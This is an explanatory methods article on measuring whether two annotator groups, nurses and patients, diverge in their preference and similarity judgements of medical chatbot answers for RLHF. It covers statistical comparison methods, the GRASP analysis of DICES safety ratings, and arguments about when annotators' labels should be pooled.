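The outputs must vary in both warmth and accuracy, since nobody can estimate how much a rater values warmth from answers that are all equally warm. The two qualities must also vary independently. For example, the company could write 20 answers of about equal length to one medical question, one for each combination of five levels of warmth and four levels of accuracy. Answers to 20 different questions would be less useful, because raters would probably compare them by topic.

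Raters who see such a set may notice that warmth keeps changing and give it more attention than usual. The company should therefore add a second set, made up of ordinary chatbot answers to another question. A dimension that appears on both maps is also less likely to be an accident of one small sample, which was the problem with the maps of 15 disordered voices.

Every nurse and patient judges the same answers and repeats about a fifth of the judgements a week later. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 101 papers on subjective annotation, recommends a pilot round before the formal one. It also recommends asking annotators for the reasons behind their labels, and for their experiences, values and beliefs as well as basic demographics. Someone who has lived with a chronic illness for 20 years may judge more like a nurse than like other patients, and recording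 them only as a patient would hide that. It is probably best to ask for reasons at the end, since people who must justify a choice may choose whatever is easiest to justify.

### Ratings, triplets or sorting

There are three common ways to collect similarity judgements:

| Method | Judgements for 20 outputs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how different each pair is | 190 pairs | People use the scale differently |
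| Pick the odd one out of three | 1,140 triplets | Very slow if a rater does them all |
| Sort the outputs into piles | One sorting of 20 items | Too coarse to map one person |

Twenty outputs give 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 triplets (20 × 19 × 18 / 6). Forty outputs would give 780 pairs and 9,880 triplets.

Odd-one-out judgements don't use a rating scale, so they aren't affected by raters who never use the top of one. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare written comments on school lessons and essays, which averaged about 140 words. Ten mathematics educators completed 640 triplets and seven English teachers 458. The experts earned $50 an hour and worked for three to five hours each, so a triplet took roughly three to five minutes and cost about $2.30 to $3.90. At that pace, all 1,140 triplets would take one person more than 50 hours.

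Instead of every possible triplet, a company can use a well-chosen set of 67 that shows each pair of 20 outputs together at least once. Judging the set takes three to five hours. But picking the odd one out doesn't show how different it is, so 67 choices are seldom enough to map one person's judgments. They can be enough to map a group's judgments if different members judge different triplets.

Nam and colleagues told their experts which kind of similarity to judge, for example what change a comment asks the student to make. That suits a study of one known quality, but a company that wants to discover which dimensions people use should ask only which answer is most different. Of the automatic methods Nam and colleagues tested, language models matched the experts best, but not well enough to replace them.

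In a sorting task, the dissimilarity of two answers is the share of a group's members who put them in different piles. If 12 of 20 nurses separate two answers, their dissimilarity is 0.6. Sorting is quick, but each person's dissimilarity table contains only zeros and ones. For the nurses and patients, pair ratings are probably worth the extra time, because the company can then fit INDSCAL weights for each person.

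The raters should state their preferences in a separate session, so that the answer they like doesn't influence how different the two answers seem. This session can cover many more questions, because nobody has to compare every answer with every other. It also helps to ask raters whether each answer is acceptable. When Chua and colleagues did this, the answers in position C were the single winner on only 14 of 107 prompts, but a majority accepted them on 73. If nurses and patients prefer different answers but accept both, the company loses little by choosing either.

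A full study is affordable for a company that plans to buy 100,000 labels. Suppose each person rates 190 pairs for similarity and makes 200 preference judgements, then repeats a fifth of each. That is 468 judgements, or 15.6 hours at two minutes each. Twenty nurses and 20 patients would need 624 hours, which would cost $31,200 at $50 an hour. The second set of outputs would add about 300 hours.

### Comparing two maps

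The company now has a similarity map for each group. The rotation and size of each map are arbitrary, so the company first lines the maps up with Procrustes analysis:

1. Centre both maps at zero and scale each so that its squared coordinates add up to 1.
2. Rotate, flip and resize one map until its points lie as close as possible to the same points on the other.
3. Add up the squared distances that remain between matching points. The fit is 1 minus this sum.

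The fit between the two scaled maps, written as matrices X and Y, is (Σs)², where the s are the singular values of XᵀY. It is 1 when the maps have the same shape.

Tucker's congruence coefficient compares two lists of numbers, such as the positions of the answers on one dimension of each map:

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

By a common rule of thumb, two dimensions are the same if their congruence coefficient is above 0.95 and fairly similar if it is from 0.85 to 0.94. This rule can mislead when all the loadings are positive. Suppose four rating questions have loadings of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on a general factor for nurses, and the same loadings in reverse order for patients. The coefficient is 0.94, although the questions that matter most to nurses matter least to patients. Subtracting each list's mean first gives an ordinary correlation, which is −1 here. Positions on a centred map already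 average zero, so they don't have this problem.

The RV coefficient applies the same formula to whole maps, using the entries of the two double-centred tables from classical scaling as the x's and y's. Rotating a map doesn't change its table, so the maps don't need to be aligned first, and they can have different numbers of dimensions.

For example, four answers that combine high or low accuracy with high or low warmth form a square on the nurses' map.

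| Patients' judgements | Procrustes fit | RV |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the nurses' | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Warmth axis half as long | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Warmth not noticed | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Warmth noticed equally but disliked | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fit here is high, at 0.90, despite a large difference in weights. The last row shows a difference in direction, which is detectable only from the preferences.

Unrelated maps don't have a fit of zero, because the method looks for the best rotation. Two random maps of eight answers have an average fit of about 0.2, and two random maps of 20 answers about 0.08. Noise works the other way and lowers the fit between groups that judge alike. The best benchmark is therefore the fit between two random halves of the same group. If the nurses' map fits the patients' map at 0.70 and two halves of the nurses fit each other at 0.71, the maps give no reason to think that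 the groups differ. (The halves need to be compared with equally small samples from each group, since maps from fewer people are noisier.)

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

For preferences, a simple measure of agreement is the correlation between the share of nurses and the share of patients who choose answer A, taken across all the comparisons. Chance variation lowers this correlation, as it did for the voice experts. When the two groups may differ in reliability, the correction is

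corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of group 1 × reliability of group 2)

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.60 and 0.50. The corrected value is 0.30 / √(0.60 × 0.50) = 0.55, so the groups' stable preferences are related but clearly different. If both reliabilities are only 0.30, the corrected value is 0.30 / √(0.30 × 0.30) = 1.0, and the same observed correlation gives no sign of divergence.

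A corrected value of 1.0 doesn't prove that the groups agree, because the reliabilities are estimates. If both were really 0.40, the corrected value would be 0.75. The observed correlation is uncertain too. With 20 comparisons, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from about −0.16 to 0.66, which includes both no correlation and a fairly strong one. With 200 comparisons, the interval is 0.17 to 0.42. Dividing by 0.55, as in the more reliable case, gives 0.31 to 0.77, which excludes full agreement.

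The reliability in this formula should measure how well a second sample of nurses would reproduce the first sample's shares. To estimate it, the analyst splits the nurses into random halves, correlates the halves' shares and adjusts the correlation upwards to account for the full sample size. The correlation between each nurse's first and second answers is the wrong measure, because nurses who repeat themselves perfectly can still differ from each other. An analyst who used it would attribute differences among nurses to their profession. Repeated answers can instead show whether nurses disagree because of stable personal tastes or carelessness.

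Reliability also determines how many people each group needs. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) calculates a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that even a perfect model could reach with people's average ratings, as the square root of those ratings' reliability. People disagreed so much about how safe a street looked in a photograph that a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. The ceiling was 0.37 for one rating per photograph, 0.78 for ten and 0.87 for twenty. If preferences for medical answers are as noisy as that, we would learn little about either group from a study with five nurses and five patients.

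### Predicting one group's choices from the other's

A correlation treats every comparison alike. A prediction test shows whether what a model learns from one group applies to the other. The company trains one reward model on nurses' choices, another on the same number of patients' choices and a third on an equally large mixture. It then tests all three on new comparisons judged by people whose choices it did not use for training. The results might look like this:

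| Trained on | Accuracy for nurses | Accuracy for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 72% | 58% |
| Patients | 63% | 64% |
| Both | 69% | 62% |

The right comparison is down each column. The nurses' model predicts nurses 9 points better than the patients' model does, and the patients' model predicts patients 6 points better than the nurses' model does. Reading across the rows is misleading because nurses in this example choose more consistently, so any model that captures part of their taste can predict them fairly well. This is why the patients' model can do almost equally well for both groups even though they choose differently.

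If patients had the same taste as nurses and were only less careful, the numbers in each column would be about equal. A model trained on noisier labels may do slightly worse, but it would do so for both groups. The last row shows that pooling lowers scores by 3 points for nurses and 2 for patients.

The people in the test need to be new to the model. If it has already seen a particular nurse's choices, it may have learned her personal taste, which could then be mistaken for evidence of a taste shared by nurses.

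### Shuffling groups and resampling people

Any measure will differ somewhat between two groups by chance. A permutation test estimates how much. The analyst shuffles the labels "nurse" and "patient" among the 40 people, keeps each person's judgements together, and recalculates the measure. After many repetitions, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that give at least as large a difference as the real labels. If 12 of 999 shuffles do so, p is 0.013. Shuffling individual judgements instead of people would make the test far too optimistic, because it would treat 190 ratings by one nurse as if 190 nurses had given them.

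Small groups limit how low the test's p-value can go. Ten people can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 1/126, or about 0.008. Six people can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so with three experts and three laypeople, even perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.10.

A low p-value means that the two groups are not interchangeable, but they may still have the same preferences. One group may be more careless or more severe, or the groups may have worked under different conditions.

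Bootstrapping gives a range for the size of the difference. The analyst draws a new sample of 20 nurses from the original 20, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. She does the same for the patients and the outputs, recalculates the measure, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. When she measures agreement within a group, she has to leave out pairs of the same person, since they agree perfectly.

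Analysts often resample only the items, which can make the result look far more certain than it is. Suppose that ten patients each make 200 choices and the company wants to know how often patients choose the warmer answer. Treating the 2,000 choices as independent gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. But if patients' rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is at least 15 / √10, or 4.7 points. Another thousand choices from the same ten people would hardly reduce it. Resampling only the people ignores the uncertainty from the choice of outputs, because it treats these outputs as the only ones that matter.

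### Whether a score means the same in both groups

When annotators give scores instead of choosing between answers, equal scores may not mean equal judgements. Psychologists call the necessary condition measurement invariance. A simple model of a score is

score = intercept + loading × quality + error

where the loading is the number of points by which the score rises when the quality rises by one unit. With several dimensions, each has its own loading. Invariance has three levels:

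1. Both groups use the same dimensions. An analyst can then say that they are judging the same things.
2. The loadings are also the same, so a given difference in quality changes the score equally in both groups.
3. The intercepts are the same as well, and only then do equal scores mean equal quality.

Suppose nurses give an answer with danger d a score of 1 + 0.8d, and patients give it 2 + 0.8d. Both groups rank answers in the same order. But if the company removes every answer that scores 4 or more, it will remove answers with a danger of at least 3.75 using the nurses' scores and at least 2.5 using the patients'. Subtracting one point from the patients' scores fixes this. Having annotators choose between two answers avoids the problem, because a constant added to both scores cancels out.

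Different loadings are harder to correct for. If the groups judge on a single dimension that loads positively in both, rescaling still works. With two or more dimensions, the groups can rank the same answers differently, and rescaling their overall scores will not make the rankings match.

Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues (2008), in *Structural Equivalence of the Values Domain Across Cultures*, studied the first level on a large scale. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz had proposed that values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as security and openness to new experience, on opposite sides. Using samples from 38 countries, Fontaine and colleagues tested whether each sample's structure differed from the common one by more than sampling error would produce. The circle was a good general description, and sampling error accounted for many of the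 departures from it. But some differences were systematic, and the contrast between protective and growth-oriented values was sharper in more developed countries. A shared structure doesn't show that people in different countries care equally about each value, or that they use the survey's scale in the same way.

People who annotate AI responses can differ widely in severity. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three experts who rated AI responses about mental health on a five-point scale. Rater A's scores were on average 0.55 points higher than Rater C's. That gap would be easy to remove, but on the question about boundaries Rater C gave 332 of 360 responses a 2, and no rescaling can recover an order from scores that are nearly all the same. When Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. The paper treats this as a sign of systematic disagreement,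 but it tells us little because Rater C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases.

### GRASP and the DICES safety ratings

Researchers have already applied parts of this procedure to chatbot safety. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had 123 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 57 women and 47 men.

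Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compared agreement within and between demographic groups in these data. Within a group they used Krippendorff's alpha. Between groups they used a similar measure, cross-replication reliability, which only compares raters from different groups. They divided one by the other to get a group association index:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

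An index of 1 means that a group's members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. A higher value suggests that the group has its own perspective.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within | Agreement with others | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
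| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested these values by shuffling the raters' demographic profiles. They examined many groups, so they also applied a correction that limits the share of false discoveries. Only the White men's index remained significant. There were only nine of them, and they called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. Latine women's agreement with other people also remained significant, but it was unusually high, whereas we would expect a group with a separate view to agree less with others.

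The GAI has a weakness that the figures for men and women reveal. There is only one figure for agreement between men and women, 0.175, yet the index is above 1 for men and below 1 for women. The difference arises because men agreed with each other more. Dividing by both groups' internal agreement, as in the correction for unreliability, gives 0.175 / √(0.187 × 0.160) = 1.01. Men and women therefore agreed with each other about as much as their internal agreement would lead us to expect. For the White men, the corrected figure is about 0.9 if the other 95 raters agreed among themselves at about 0.17. That is a modest difference for the clearest case in the data. (These corrected figures are original calculations.)

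Later studies give mixed evidence on how much demographic background matters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found only a weak demographic signal in the DICES ratings but a strong one, especially for age, in a larger collection of toxicity ratings. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. Gender made only a small difference. A randomly chosen woman had a 55% chance of rating an image's harm to herself higher than a randomly chosen man rated its harm to himself.

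Black raters had the highest index of any ethnic group in that study, at 1.12. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), which reports matching figures, shows that Black raters' agreement with each other was ordinary, at 0.257, but their agreement with everyone else was the lowest of the five ethnic groups, at 0.230. An analyst should therefore always report in-group and cross-group agreement along with the index.

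### Effects that cancel out

Agreement measures like these average over all the items, which makes it hard to see what a group reacts to. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) point out in *Are we chasing ghosts?* that combining items can also hide disagreement between groups. Suppose men find one comment harmless and another toxic, while women do the reverse. If an analyst pools the ratings for both comments, half of each group's ratings are low and half are high, so the groups look identical. The analyst has to compare the groups on each comment before combining the results.

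Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measure how polarised a comment's ratings are by the height of a second peak in their distribution. They then compare polarisation within real groups to polarisation within random groups of the same sizes. They estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough. Across four datasets, gender and race consistently explained some of the polarisation.

They also found that some comments stayed polarised however they grouped the available annotators. They suggest that the relevant people may be missing from the sample. A simpler explanation is that these comments had only about five annotators each. Three people who give ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get the maximum polarisation score of 1, even though three people are too few to identify two camps.

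Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, studied which features of a text divide people. In two datasets of hateful and offensive comments, they found no personal characteristic that made annotators harsher or milder overall. But in one dataset, older annotators' ratings depended more strongly on the number of hateful words in a comment than younger annotators' did. A test of overall harshness can miss this kind of difference in how annotators weight a feature.

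An earlier study of the same dataset found overall effects of background. Maurer and colleagues think their results may differ because they gave each annotator a personal intercept. Without one, 50 harsh ratings by a single older annotator can look like evidence about older people in general.

### Why disagreement does not reveal the dimension

Even a reliable difference between groups doesn't show what they disagree about, a limitation of GRASP that Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge. They also combined the 16 DICES questions into one label, which was "unsafe" if a rater objected on any of them. Two raters therefore count as agreeing even if one objected to a conversation's racism and the other to its bad medical advice.

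*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) lists several reasons why clinicians' ratings of an answer might vary widely. The prompt may leave out something important, only a few experts may have noticed a danger, or specialities may understand a criterion differently. Each calls for a different response. The developer should rewrite an incomplete prompt and define an unclear criterion, but if two cardiologists out of ten have spotted a dangerous drug interaction, the developer should check whether they are correct.

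Knowing who disagrees is not enough either, because a group's pattern doesn't necessarily predict what an individual member will do (*Beyond Consensus*, 2026). For example, patients may choose warm answers more often than nurses do, even if a third of patients prefer the plainest answer.

To identify the dimension, the company has to relate the disagreement to properties of the outputs. For each comparison, it can subtract the share of patients who chose A from the share of nurses who did, then regress this difference on how much the two answers differ in warmth and accuracy. This is possible because warmth and accuracy vary independently in the design with 20 combinations. The company can then test whether warmth explains the disagreement by making the same answers warmer without changing their medical content. If patients' choices move towards the edited answers and nurses' choices stay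 the same, warmth is very likely part of what divides them.

### Deciding whether to pool

The measures point to different actions:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Low reliability, or intervals that allow both agreement and a large difference | Collect more data, and check the instructions first |
| Corrected correlation near 1 with a narrow interval, and equally good prediction across groups | Pool |
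| Same order of outputs, but different severity or use of the scale | Rescale the scores, then pool |
| Same dimensions, but stable differences in their weights | Use one model with weights for each group or person |
| Opposite preferences on an important quality, or a dimension that only one group uses | Keep the groups' labels and scores separate |

The company should decide what counts as a large difference before it sees the results. It could sensibly base this on how much harm pooling would do. Losing 3 points of accuracy may not matter for greetings, but it matters a great deal for warnings about side effects. The threshold can also differ between qualities, so the company might pool judgements of clarity and keep judgements of warmth separate.

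If the differences within each profession are larger than the difference between professions, weights for each person are a better choice than weights for each profession, provided each person has made enough comparisons.

### Evidence, authority and the developer's own standard

Whether to pool labels depends partly on why annotators' judgements should count, which statistics can't determine. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because they represent the people affected, even if the designers disagree.

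The same measured difference between nurses and patients can call for different actions, depending on the question. If the question is whether a dosage is correct, the labels are evidence about a fact, and the company shouldn't keep two answers however strongly the groups diverge. It should give more weight to people who are likely to know, and probably consult a pharmacist. If the question is whether patients find a tone condescending, patients' labels are direct evidence and nurses' labels are at best informed guesses. Coyne recommends preserving the distribution of opinions in such cases, because a majority label would hide what the company is trying to measure.

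When annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, disagreement with the designers counts as an error. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, by selecting annotators who agreed with its researchers. Coyne argues that such a check undermines a panel's authority to represent the public, because the company removes members who disagree with it. For the same reason, he considers high agreement between annotators a poor test of quality when they are supposed to represent different views.

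A company can reasonably check whether annotators give the same answer twice, because someone who clicks at random isn't exercising the authority to judge. But it should be careful about giving more weight to the most consistent annotators, because that would give them more say than others on the same panel.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. He suggests that designers can decide on style, community standards should determine what is offensive, and a representative panel should decide how a chatbot handles political controversy. This fits well with measuring divergence one dimension at a time. His proposal doesn't specify how much each quality should count in the final reward, which he admits somebody also has to decide.

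Pooling can still be legitimate when annotators disagree, since majority rule is a common way to settle disagreements. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept majority rule when they win some votes and lose others. Measuring divergence can show whether annotators are in that position. If 40% of a panel wants the opposite of what the majority wants on a quality that affects nearly every answer, that 40% will lose nearly every time.
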